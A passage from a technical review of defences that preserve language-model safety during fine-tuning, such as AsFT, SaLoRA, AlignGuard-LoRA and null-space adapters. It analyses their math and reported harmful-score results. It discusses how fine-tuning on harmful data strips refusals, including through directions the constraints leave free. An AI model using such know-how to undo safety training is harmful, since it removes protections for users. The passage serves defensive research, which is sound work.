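Yang and colleagues begin their case for using V by describing the region around the aligned weights in which the model stays safe. They call it a narrow safety basin, long in the direction of V and very short in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They measured two other models in addition to Llama-2-7B, whose limits the previous section gave.

| Model | Limit along V | Limit along the harmful direction | Ratio |
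|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They rescaled each direction, layer by layer, to the size of that layer's weights. A limit of 0.1287 therefore means a change of about 13% of the norm of the weights, and 0.0099 means about 1%.

The asymmetry is large and appears in all three models, so it is probably real, but the exact ratios are not very reliable. The landscape plots divide a range of 1.0 (1.8 for Qwen) into 100 steps, so one step is 0.01 (0.018 for Qwen), and all three harmful limits are shorter than a step. If the limits came from the same grid, we know little more about the harmful ones than that they are shorter than one step.

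The figures for V have a different problem. The limit is the largest distance in either direction at which the model still counts as safe. Moving forwards along V continues the change that safety training made, while moving backwards leads towards the base model. A model that stayed safe far forwards but became unsafe after a short distance backwards would still get a high score. Separate limits for the two directions would be useful, since the main worry about keeping updates inside V is that fine-tuning might reverse the change safety training made.

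The safety test was also crude, because Yang and colleagues only looked for refusal phrases in the answers to 80 harmful prompts. A model pushed so far along V that it also refused harmless questions would score as perfectly safe, and a model that produced only nonsense would score as unsafe.

Even with better measurements, the comparison would be weak evidence about the rest of the space outside V. The harmful direction came from fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, which optimises for breaking refusals, so it isn't surprising that a short step along it does a lot of damage. To justify penalising everything outside V, one would want limits for ordinary directions outside V, such as updates from harmless tasks.

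### What the cosine similarities show

The evidence linking harmful updates to directions outside V is their average cosine of 0.00063 with V. Yang and colleagues produced these updates by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 purely harmful examples from each of four datasets. Random directions had an average cosine of 0.0085 with V, about 13 times as high, and Yang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that V encodes real safety features.

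But almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal. For two unrelated random vectors with n entries, the typical size of the cosine is about 0.8/√n. That is about 0.0002 for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, where n = 4096², and about 0.00001 for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. A cosine of 0.00063 is therefore no evidence that harmful updates avoid V. It is about three times the chance value for a single matrix, and the averages for the four datasets range from about half that value to four times it.

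The figure for random directions looks wrong. It is more than 40 times the expected value, and six separate averages all lie between 0.00848 and 0.00849, whereas the cosines of freshly drawn random directions should vary in sign and average close to zero. The calculation may have averaged the absolute cosines of much shorter vectors, such as single rows. An average of 0.0085 is typical for vectors of about 8,800 entries, and the rows of Llama-2-7B's matrices have 4,096 or 11,008. Alternatively, the random numbers may have had a non-zero mean. The claim that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to V depends on this baseline.

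The cosines suggest that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse the alignment difference V. If it did, its update would resemble −V and the cosine would be close to −1. Even an update that reversed only V's eight strongest directions would have a cosine of at least 0.044 in magnitude, because those directions hold at least 8/4096 of V's squared norm. The measured values are far smaller. This makes the previous section's counterexample, an update of −V that the constraint leaves unchanged, less worrying in practice. The cosines don't rule out an update that reverses V in some directions and reinforces it in others, since the two effects would cancel.

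The harmful updates in this test also can't have been rank-8 adapters, because their average effective rank was 179 and a matrix's effective rank, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't exceed its true rank. So their geometric argument comes from a less restricted kind of fine-tuning than the kind they mainly apply the penalty to. This difference matters because Springer and colleagues found that a geometric score that worked for full fine-tuning failed for LoRA.

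### Does the benefit come from V?

The penalty lowered harmful scores in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Across four fine-tuning tasks with contamination of p = 0.1, the average harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 35.5% with plain LoRA to 6.9%, against 14.5% for Safe LoRA. Average task performance rose slightly, from 63.1 to 65.6. On news classification with four models, the average harmful score fell from 43.1% to 7.6%. At much higher contamination (p from 0.3 to 0.6), it fell from 63.5% to 19.7%, a big improvement, but few developers would want to release a model with that score. The penalty also helped when the data was clean. After training on mathematics problems alone, the harmful score was 2.4% with the penalty and 8.8% without it.

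The ablation is the main evidence that direction matters. Harmful scores fell as λ increased when Yang and colleagues penalised the part of the update outside V, but not when they penalised the part along V. Weight decay would produce the same pattern, so the ablation is not strong support for anchoring to V.

| Matrix used as C | Penalising the outside part | Penalising the part along V |
|---|---|---|
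| Exact projector, invertible V | No effect | Shrinks the whole update |
| Shortcut, small V | Shrinks nearly the whole update | Almost no effect |
| Projector onto a few main directions | Shrinks most of the update | Shrinks a small part |

The results rule out the first row but fit the other two. With the shortcut and a small V, the "along V" penalty multiplies the update by factors averaging 0.001 and then squares the result, so even λ = 100 would barely affect training. In that case, the ablation compares a strong penalty with almost no penalty, regardless of V's direction.

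A simple control that trains with the penalty λ‖BA‖², without V, would settle most of this if λ were chosen to make the final updates the same size as they are with V. If harmful scores are also the same, the base checkpoint isn't contributing anything. Replacing V with a random matrix of the same size would be another good test.

Among the baselines, Lisa is the closest to such a control. It trains on safety data and limits drift with a penalty on the distance moved. Starting from the aligned model, Lisa had a harmful score of 5.6% on sentiment classification, compared with 6.0% for AsFT. On mathematics, Lisa scored 16.0% and AsFT 14.4%, and on general instructions they scored 4.8% and 3.2%. AsFT was far ahead only on news classification, with 4.0% against 16.8%. The comparison is unfair because Lisa uses safety data, but it suggests that combining a few safety examples with a limit on drift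 can preserve much of the model's safety without V. AsFT still has the advantage of needing no safety data, and its mathematics accuracy was clearly higher (26.0% against 19.4%).

### How strong the penalty should be

Yang and colleagues varied λ on three tasks with p = 0.1. Each cell shows the harmful score, then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

| λ | News classification | Mathematics | Sentiment classification |
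|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LoRA) | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 26.0 | 48.0 / 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 / 83.9 | 13.5 / 24.8 | 9.2 / 93.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 / 81.9 | 1.2 / 18.6 | 2.4 / 91.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 / 74.5 | 0.4 / 15.6 | 1.2 / 89.5 |

They recommend any λ between 0.1 and 10. This range seems about right for the two classification tasks, but its upper end is too high for mathematics, where λ = 10 reduces accuracy by more than a quarter. Mathematics is also the task on which plain LoRA did the most damage, so the choice of λ matters most there. A range of 0.1 to 2 would be safer for a task that is difficult to learn.

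The mathematics column also conflicts with the main results. At λ = 1 the harmful score is 3.2%, but it is 14.4% in the main experiment, which appears to use the same settings. The penalty raises accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0% in the main experiment but lowers it from 26.0% to 23.8% in this sweep. The figures are identical but swapped, so one of the tables probably contains a mistake. The claim that AsFT improves mathematics accuracy shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats the experiment.

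Comparing the λ = 100 row with the accuracy of the untouched aligned model would be another way to tell the two readings apart, and would take almost no extra work. Weight decay with a large λ holds the adapter near zero, so the model should perform as it did before fine-tuning. If the penalty really left V's main directions free, the model could keep learning within them, and accuracy should level off somewhere higher.

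AsFT also kept harmful scores low over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that add special safety examples to the training data. A norm penalty should have this effect. A higher learning rate normally moves the weights further in the same number of steps, but with a norm penalty the update settles where the task and penalty gradients balance, and the learning rate mainly affects how quickly it gets there. This robustness is useful, but again it doesn't depend on V.

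### Full fine-tuning, and training without a base model

The objective doesn't require an adapter. In full fine-tuning, ΔW is the whole change to a matrix, and the penalty applies to it directly. Yang and colleagues tried this on news classification at four contamination ratios from 0 to 0.2. The average harmful score fell from 22.0% to 5.0%, while accuracy went from 87.9% to 88.3%. Training on eight A100 GPUs took 7.5% longer and used 8.3% more memory, so the overhead isn't a serious obstacle. The result is consistent with either reading of the penalty. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and a penalty on the size of the update would partly make up for that.

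Developers who can't get the base checkpoint can use a variant that suppresses directions learned from harmful data. It protects less than the version that uses V, and its protection weakens more as contamination rises. On 1,000 examples, its harmful score was 8.4% at p = 0.05, 15.6% at p = 0.15 and 26.0% at p = 0.2, while its accuracy stayed about the same as plain LoRA's.

This weaker variant may be the best evidence that direction matters. It is meant to suppress only the estimated harmful directions, so general shrinkage is a less obvious explanation for its benefit. This would also explain why it is weaker than a penalty on nearly everything, since harmful updates can take directions it doesn't penalise. However, the paper gives no separate formula for the variant, so how much of the update it leaves free is uncertain.

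### Penalties with a different anchor

*AlignGuard-LoRA* puts its main penalty on the opposite side. It suppresses the part of the update inside a sensitive subspace, which it estimates without V. If P is the projector onto that subspace, the objective is:

L = L_task + λ_A‖F^½PΔW‖² + λ_T‖H^½(I − P)ΔW‖² + λ_NC·E

F is the Fisher information matrix described in the previous section, and P keeps its leading directions. The first penalty is therefore larger for changes along directions to which the loss is more sensitive. If F = diag(9, 1), a unit change along the first axis is penalised nine times as heavily as one along the second. The second penalty stabilises the part meant to learn the task, with an optional weighting matrix H. The last term, E, penalises interference between the two parts.

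The method's main weakness is that it computes F from the task loss rather than a loss that measures refusals. F's leading directions are those where the fine-tuning gradients are largest, and for clean data those are mostly the directions the task needs. The method's check with synthetic updates doesn't rule this out, because a direction that strongly affects the model's overall behaviour could also reduce refusals. Penalising updates along these directions may slow learning more than it protects safety. The method looks more promising for contaminated data, because the gradients of the harmful examples then contribute to F.

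The scale of F also affects the balance between the two penalties. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the recommended settings, λ_A = 0.25 and λ_T = 0.5. If H is the identity, the method penalises a sensitive direction more heavily than an ordinary one only where F's eigenvalue is above 2. F is an average of squared gradients, and gradients in a trained model are often small, so the eigenvalues could easily be below 2. The method would then penalise the supposedly free part more than the protected part.

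The interference term E combines a measure of whether PΔW and (I − P)ΔW change the same coordinates with a measure of whether they are geometrically separate. The two parts are orthogonal by construction, so the angle between them is always 90 degrees and penalising it would not affect training. They can still overlap in coordinates. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both use both coordinates.

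*AlignGuard-LoRA* reports losing up to 50% less safety than standard fine-tuning. Its main test is a new set of 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmless questions and half harmful requests. But in an independent test by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, attack success with AlignGuard-LoRA was higher than with plain LoRA on Llama and practically the same on Gemma (see the table in the previous section). Instruction-following scores on Gemma were also almost the same, at 84.39% with the penalties and 84.42% without, so the penalties may hardly have affected training there.

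This result complicates the weight-decay reading of AsFT. If H was the identity, the λ_T term was close to a weight penalty of strength 0.5, and AsFT at λ = 0.5 cut the harmful score on news classification from 17.6% to 5.2%. The two implementations may scale their penalties differently. A penalty of this size may also be too weak for a longer run, since Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 20,000 examples for three epochs, about three times as many steps. They didn't include AsFT in the comparison, so it's unclear whether its results would hold under those conditions.

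A penalty can also apply to the model's activations instead of its weights. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a projection constraint to protect the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that influences whether the model refuses. Peng and colleagues combine their input-side projector with a similar penalty on changes in the model's internal features. These penalties require prompts on which to measure the activations, but they can reflect the combined effect of all the adapters, which a separate penalty on each weight matrix can't do.

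## Building a frozen safety projection into the adapter

Unlike a penalty, a projector inside the adapter completely removes the suppressed part of the update. SaLoRA (Li et al., ICLR 2025) uses such a projector to remove the part of each update that lies inside a safety subspace, whereas AsFT suppresses the part outside its subspace. SaLoRA builds its subspace from activations instead of V, so it needs no base checkpoint.

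### From harmful prompts to a fixed matrix

1. For every matrix W that will receive an adapter, take the 32 leading left singular vectors of its outputs WX on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers as the columns of U. No other 32 directions capture more of the layer's output on these prompts.
2. Compute C = I − UUᵀ and freeze it.
3. Initialise B and A from task data, and subtract their starting contribution from W so that the model's behaviour doesn't change. Call the result W′.
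4. Train B and A as usual, with the layer computing W′x + CBAx.

The prompts come from AdvBench. Li and colleagues use 70% of it to build C and the rest to test the result.

The projection can be built and applied with little memory. Instead of storing every output y, the code can keep a running sum of yyᵀ, whose leading eigenvectors give the same U. C is as large as W, but training only requires storing U, because CB = B − U(UᵀB). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, U has 131,072 entries, compared with nearly 17 million for C.

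SaLoRA adds a hyperparameter, the safety rank, although Li and colleagues say it requires no additional ones. They set the rank to 32 for all four models they tested.

### What the projection guarantees

The columns of U are perpendicular and of length one, so UᵀU = I. It follows that

UᵀC = Uᵀ − UᵀUUᵀ = Uᵀ − Uᵀ = 0.

SaLoRA's update is ΔW = C(BA − B₀A₀), where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values, so UᵀΔWx = 0 for every input x. This means the adapter adds nothing along the 32 protected directions on any prompt, including harmless and unfamiliar ones.

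C also removes the part of the gradient along U before it reaches either adapter matrix. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW, then the gradient is CGAᵀ for B and BᵀCG for A.

Having C in the layer is safer than only projecting the gradients, because the constraint then holds with any optimiser, while common optimisers can undo a gradient projection. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 2), so a step along (2, −1) is allowed. Adam's first step rescales every coordinate to the same size, which turns the projected gradient (2, −1) into a step along (1, −1). That step overlaps with the protected direction, since their dot product is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1.

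The 32 directions don't contain all of the layer's output on harmful prompts, so Li and colleagues also bound the overlap with the remainder. Let D = (BA − B₀A₀)X be the adapter's change on the sampled inputs before C acts on it. The layer then adds CD, and its overlap with the original outputs satisfies

‖(CD)ᵀWX‖ = ‖DᵀCWX‖ ≤ ‖D‖ × ‖CWX‖ = ‖D‖ × σ₃₃

where the norm is the largest singular value and σ₃₃ is the 33rd singular value of WX. C deletes the first 32 singular components, which leaves the 33rd as the largest. Without C, the same argument gives ‖D‖ × σ₁.

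For example, let WX = diag(10, 1) with a safety rank of 1, so that U = (1, 0) and C = diag(0, 1). Let D = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose norm is 3. Adding C changes the overlap from [[20, 1], [10, 2]], with a norm of about 22.4, to [[0, 1], [0, 2]], with a norm of about 2.2, which is within the bound of 3 × 1.

This helps more when the singular values fall quickly. If σ₃₃ is half of σ₁, the bound only halves. Anyone applying SaLoRA should compute σ₃₃/σ₁ for every layer, since it takes almost no extra computation once the singular values are available. The bound also grows with ‖D‖, which no term in SaLoRA limits, so a long run or a high learning rate can make the overlap large even when σ₃₃ is small. A penalty on the size of the update would tighten the bound directly, without requiring V or more harmful prompts.

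### What can still change

In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 4,064 directions remain free. Changes in these can affect refusals, and not only through the rescaling between layers.

An adapter on a query matrix can change the model's attention even if the protected part of the query stays fixed. SaLoRA's 16.8 million trainable parameters at rank 32 match adapters on two square matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, most likely the usual query and value matrices. The inner product of a query vector with an earlier token's key vector determines how much attention that token receives. Suppose the query is (5, 0), with the first coordinate protected, and the key is (1, 1), so their inner product is 5. If the adapter adds (0, 4) to the query, the protected coordinate stays at 5 but the inner product rises to 9, so the model attends to different parts of the prompt.

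A bigger gap is that the projection doesn't stop changes in earlier layers from affecting the protected directions of later ones. Peng and colleagues object to weight constraints because frozen weights pass on any change in their input. This objection applies especially to SaLoRA, which lets even the first adapter change its output on harmful prompts, as long as the change lies outside U. Since UᵀΔW = 0, a change Δh in a later layer's input changes that layer's output along U by UᵀWΔh. For example, suppose an earlier adapter adds (0, 1), which its own projector allows. If the next matrix is W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] with U = (1, 0), it turns this change into (1, 1), which has a component of 1 along the protected direction.

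Li and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B-Instruct suggest that the unprotected changes can affect safety. The model answered 47.8% of the harmful test prompts unsafely before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca with SaLoRA, it answered 31.7% unsafely at rank 16 and 36.5% at rank 32. A method that only preserved existing behaviour would have left the rate near 47.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that training weakened other features and so made the safety features relatively stronger. Changes that can improve refusals this much could presumably also damage them.

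### The argument that harmless training disturbs safety weights

Li and colleagues support their design with a short proof. They assume that some part of the weight matrix, W_S, is responsible for safety. Let X now stand for the layer's inputs on harmless training prompts, and let N be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to ΔW is NXᵀ. Multiplying W_S by its transpose gives W_S XNᵀ, and they derive

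‖W_S XNᵀ‖ ≥ σ_min(N) × ‖W_S X‖ > γ × σ_min(N)

where σ_min(N) is the smallest singular value of N, and the norms are square roots of sums of squared entries. The proof needs the assumption that harmless prompts also activate the safety weights, so that ‖W_S X‖ exceeds some positive γ. Li and colleagues take this from earlier studies of safety-related neurons. If it holds, the gradient from harmless data isn't orthogonal to the safety weights, and training will disturb them.

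The assumption is plausible, but the bound is probably vacuous in practice. N has one column per token. A padding token has no effect on the loss, so its column is zero, which makes σ_min(N) zero. The inequality also requires N to have no more columns than rows, but a batch of 16 examples with 300 tokens each gives N 4,800 columns and only 4,096 rows. In either case, the proof shows only that the overlap is at least zero.

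The proposition also doesn't show whether the disturbance weakens or strengthens refusals. It concerns the wrong side of the matrix for SaLoRA, because the product W_S XNᵀ compares the input directions that the gradient and the safety weights respond to, while C restricts output directions. For example, let W_S = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], let a harmless input be (2, 1), and let the gradient with respect to the output be (0, 3). The gradient with respect to ΔW is then [[0, 0], [6, 3]], and its overlap with W_S, as the proposition measures it, is 6.

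SaLoRA's projector for the output direction (1, 0) is C = diag(0, 1). Multiplying the gradient by C on the left leaves it unchanged, so the overlap is still 6. Multiplying by diag(0, 1) on the right gives [[0, 0], [0, 3]], and the overlap is zero. So the proposition supports an input-side constraint. SaLoRA may still work, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Starting the adapter from the task

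Plain LoRA starts with B at zero. SaLoRA starts with weights that already matter for the task, which takes three steps:

- Pass task examples through the model and take the top 32 left singular vectors of the layer's outputs as the columns of a matrix U_t.
- Compute the singular value decomposition of W, and keep its top r components as ŪS̄V̄ᵀ, where r is the adapter's rank.
- Set B₀ = U_tU_tᵀŪ√S̄ and A₀ = √S̄V̄ᵀ.

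The product B₀A₀ is the strongest part of W, restricted to the output directions that the task uses. A simpler choice would be B₀ = U_t and A₀ = U_tᵀW, whose product is the best low-rank imitation of W on the task data. Li and colleagues reject it because A₀ would then carry all of W's scale, which would unbalance the gradients of the two matrices. (Their summary of the training procedure nevertheless points back to the simpler formula, so a reimplementation should state which one it uses.)

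Since the adapter no longer starts at zero, SaLoRA cancels its initial value by replacing the frozen weight W with the residual W′ = W − CB₀A₀. Then W′ + CB₀A₀ = W, so the model initially behaves as before. The residual must include C because subtracting B₀A₀ alone would start training from W − UUᵀB₀A₀, a model that has lost part of its weights in the directions that SaLoRA is meant to protect.

Li and colleagues also trained SaLoRA with plain LoRA's initialisation, and its average accuracy on commonsense tasks fell below plain LoRA's. They suggest that the frozen module makes convergence harder by projecting the gradient. This is odd if U is a narrow safety subspace, because removing so few directions should hardly slow training. The projection would slow training much only if the task's gradients were concentrated in U. That would mean U contains directions the model uses for ordinary language,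 which is the risk already noted for subspaces built from harmful prompts alone.

A frozen projector doesn't always slow learning. Zhang and colleagues built one into the input side of the adapter and, with zero initialisation, reached 26.2% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 23.8% for plain LoRA. Even if plain LoRA's true figure is 26.0%, as the conflicting *AsFT* results allow, the projector did not reduce accuracy. Their own initialisation raised accuracy to 28.0%. It takes the opposite approach to SaLoRA's, starting the adapter from the components of W that matter least on harmful prompts.

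### Saving the adapter

After training, C can be multiplied into B once, giving B′ = CB, which has the same shape as B. A user also needs CB₀ and A₀ to reconstruct the residual weight, so the saved file is twice the size of a plain LoRA adapter. At rank 32 on Llama-2-7B in 16-bit precision, the file is about 67 MB instead of 34 MB, which is negligible next to the size of the model.

The complete update, B′A − CB₀A₀, is the difference of two rank-r products, so its rank can be as high as 2r. SaLoRA at rank 32 can therefore make a higher-rank change than plain LoRA at rank 32, although both train the same number of parameters. One could also store the update as an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2r, by putting B′ and −CB₀ side by side and stacking A on top of A₀. Standard software could then load it without any SaLoRA-specific code.

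The saved adapter no longer contains a separate C. If someone continues training it with ordinary LoRA code, the constraint is gone.

### Accuracy on commonsense tasks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 commonsense reasoning examples and tested it on eight benchmarks. They compared SaLoRA with plain LoRA and two variants designed to improve task performance, DoRA and PiSSA, neither of which has a safety mechanism. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and PiSSA starts the adapter from the leading singular components of W. Each cell shows the average accuracy, then the harmful score, both in per cent.

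| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59.2 / 7.8 | 60.5 / 5.8 | 62.8 / 8.5 |
| DoRA | 61.3 / 2.9 | 61.9 / 7.8 | 63.5 / 9.4 |
| PiSSA | 61.2 / 5.8 | 61.9 / 9.4 | 65.9 / 10.1 |
| SaLoRA | 62.9 / 0.0 | 62.3 / 1.4 | 65.7 / 0.7 |

SaLoRA has the lowest harmful score at every rank and the highest accuracy at all but rank 64, where PiSSA is slightly ahead. The harmful scores come from only about 150 prompts, so the gap at rank 32 is roughly two unsafe answers against eight or nine. The same pattern at all three ranks is more convincing than that gap alone.

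The accuracy advantage is less solid, because much of it comes from one benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, SaLoRA scored 47.6% at rank 32 and LoRA scored 31.1%, not far above guessing. Without HellaSwag, the rank-32 averages are 64.4% for SaLoRA and 64.7% for LoRA. SaLoRA still leads LoRA by about 1.9 points at rank 16 and 0.7 at rank 64, where it trails PiSSA by 1.5 points.

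The initialisation could also explain SaLoRA's remaining advantage. Without it, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA, so the frozen module C seems to reduce accuracy and the better starting point seems to make up for the loss. Training plain LoRA from SaLoRA's initialisation, without C, would show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The same run would also test the safety claim, since a different starting point might change how much training damages safety.

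Fine-tuning on the commonsense data did fairly little harm to safety, even with plain LoRA. Alpaca raised the harmful score more, to 31.7% at rank 32. SaLoRA held it to 4.4%, well below the score for Safe LoRA, which applies a single projection after training.

### Probe accuracy and cost

To test whether SaLoRA preserves the model's internal features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of the original model to separate harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned models. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer after plain LoRA, but with SaLoRA it stayed close to the original model's.

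The projector doesn't block shifts passed on from earlier layers. These could have accumulated until the probes failed, but in this run they evidently didn't. The probe results are weaker evidence about refusals. They only show that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the same way, and Guo and colleagues found that a model can keep its refusal signal and still comply.

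SaLoRA takes only slightly longer than plain LoRA, so the extra time is not a reason to avoid it. For one epoch on Alpaca with an A100 GPU, preparation took 0.12 hours and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 hours for plain LoRA, a total increase of about 5%. A service that fine-tunes the same model for many customers could compute U once and reuse it, repeating only the task-specific initialisation.

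### Independent reruns

Li and colleagues' main safety comparisons use harmless fine-tuning data. Other groups have since tried SaLoRA on contaminated data and got much weaker results. In the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a different group, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), trained two newer models on 5,000 examples and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each refused.

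| Model | Training data | Before | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Alpaca | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Alpaca | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5% harmful | 100% | 6% | 12% |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA is suited to preventing accidental damage from harmless data. Their results don't really test this, because plain LoRA caused no damage for SaLoRA to prevent. It made Llama refuse more often and left Qwen almost unchanged.

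In the contaminated rows, SaLoRA helped slightly, but both models still complied with more than 80% of the harmful requests. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, the collection the original SaLoRA experiments used to build U, so an unusual type of harmful request is unlikely to explain the failure.

If the implementation was correct, the adapters never wrote anything along U, and the refusals disappeared anyway. Refusals in these models must therefore depend on more than the adapters' output in 32 directions per layer. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, and training seems to produce it through the free directions or through shifted inputs. A higher safety rank might prevent some of this but could make the task harder to learn.

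In the comparison described earlier, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also used 5% harmful data, and SaLoRA helped on Llama but not on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues, who used 10% harmful data by default, tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out of their comparison because, they report, its results were consistently below all their other baselines. They give no figures, so their reproduction may have been faulty. But none of the three groups found the strong protection that Li and colleagues reported, so I would not rely on SaLoRA alone for data that might contain harmful examples.

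### Later adapters with a frozen projector

Later designs keep the frozen projector but tend to move it to the input side, as Peng and colleagues do. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the layer computes W′x + BAPx, where P removes the directions that harmful prompts occupy in the layer's input.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same structure, but to make a model forget concepts with both harmless and harmful uses. Its Projected LoRA multiplies each input by a fixed projector before it reaches the adapter, so the update is zero for inputs in a chosen "boundary" subspace. As with SaLoRA, the projector can be folded into the weights after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

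## Using orthogonal and null-space adapters from continual learning

Frozen projectors come from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and the weakening of refusals looks like a case of it, with safety training as the first task and the new data as the second. If so, fine-tuning should suppress the part of each update that overlaps with what safety training depends on and leave the rest unconstrained.

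### O-LoRA's penalty

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed O-LoRA, which trains a separate adapter for each task. When task t begins, it freezes the adapters of all earlier tasks, adds a new one and trains it with this objective:

L = L_task + λ Σ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², summed over the earlier tasks i

(Their paper swaps the letters A and B. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty in the notation used here.)

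Each entry of BᵢᵀBₜ is the dot product of a column of the old matrix and a column of the new one, so the penalty reaches zero only when the new adapter's output directions are all perpendicular to the old one's. It constrains the output side of the update by suppressing the part that lies in the earlier adapter's column space. Suppose the update is [[3, 1], [4, 2]], with Bₜ equal to the update and Aₜ equal to the identity, and an earlier safety adapter has the single column (1, 0). At λ = 1, the penalty is 3² + 1² = 10 and acts only on the top row. If V's main direction is also (1, 0), AsFT penalises the bottom row instead.

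The method assumes that an earlier adapter's B matrix, Bᵢ, spans the directions to protect. Let G be the gradient of the first task's loss with respect to W. A small update ΔW changes that loss by roughly the sum of the products of matching entries of G and ΔW, which is zero if every column of ΔW is perpendicular to every column of G. Storing all the old gradients would take too much memory, so Wang and colleagues use Bᵢ in their place. This should work because Bᵢ starts at zero, and each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of GAᵢᵀ, whose columns are combinations of G's columns.

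But this only shows that Bᵢ lies within the gradient directions. Bᵢ has at most r independent columns, while the gradients over a training run can span many more directions, so a new adapter can be orthogonal to Bᵢ and still disturb the first task. Wang and colleagues present the assumption as a hypothesis and support it with results.

The penalty can also shrink without any change to the update. For example, dividing Bₜ by 10 and multiplying Aₜ by 10 leaves the update the same but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. A penalty on BᵢᵀBₜAₜ would prevent this.

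Wang and colleagues trained T5-large, an older language model, on five text-classification tasks in sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 43.7% with one adapter trained throughout, 66.4% with a new adapter for each task and no penalty, and 75.8% with both new adapters and the penalty. More than two thirds of the improvement came from using separate adapters.

The O-LoRA experiment with LLaMA-7B is closer to the safety problem, because it measures whether a model keeps a general ability after narrow training. After instruction training on Alpaca, the model scored 37.5% on a broad knowledge test. Training on the classification tasks lowered the score to 23.3% with a single adapter, 28.6% with separate adapters and 33.6% with O-LoRA.

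### A chat model has no safety adapter

O-LoRA needs a B matrix from the first task. A released chat model doesn't have one, because its developer has already merged the safety training into the weights, so the protected directions have to come from somewhere else.

One option is to replace Bᵢ with the top k output directions of V. This keeps updates orthogonal to V's main directions, as described earlier, but ordinary tasks may also depend on those directions.

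Another option is to train a new safety adapter on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then freeze it. But a chat model already refuses most plainly harmful requests, so the training loss on them is small and the adapter mostly learns to correct the model's remaining errors, such as its responses to jailbreaks. The adapter's columns may therefore miss the directions that produce the existing refusals.

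The remaining source is data, either the gradients of a safety loss or the activations that harmful prompts produce.

O-LoRA does little for safety if nobody gives it safety directions to avoid. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn and measured a composite safety score, where higher is better. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain LoRA and to 48.7 with O-LoRA. Their version of O-LoRA reserved a subspace for each domain but none for safety, so it could protect medicine from law, but the medical adapter, trained first, had nothing to avoid. The result is therefore not evidence against O-LoRA with a proper safety adapter, which would take little compute to test.

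### Making the update ignore harmful prompts

Null-space methods use the input-side constraint ΔWX = 0, where X holds a layer's inputs on harmful prompts, one column per token. This constraint suppresses the part of the update that acts on these inputs.

In the exact version, the projector Π keeps only the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero. Since vᵀXXᵀv = ‖Xᵀv‖² for any direction v, these are the directions perpendicular to every collected input.

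If the constraint holds exactly in every adapted matrix, fine-tuning can't change the model's output on the collected prompts. We can prove this by induction over the adapted matrices, in the order the fine-tuned model uses them when it processes one of these prompts.

1. Only frozen parts of the model come before the first adapted matrix, so its inputs are the same as before fine-tuning.
2. Suppose some adapted matrix receives its original input h at every token. Its output is (W + ΔW)h = Wh, also the original value. Everything between this matrix and the next adapted one is frozen, including the attention calculation, the rescaling and the activation functions. The next matrix therefore receives its original inputs too.
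3. The same step carries the argument through to the last layer, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token as it did before.

This is a much stronger guarantee than SaLoRA's output-side projection gives.

The proof requires the constraint on every matrix that training changes. It also requires X to contain every token of the prompt, because attention at the last token uses all the earlier ones. If X covers only the prompts, the guarantee covers only the first token of the answer. Each answer token then becomes an input, and the adapter can change how the model processes it. Including the aligned model's refusals in X would extend the guarantee to the whole refusal.

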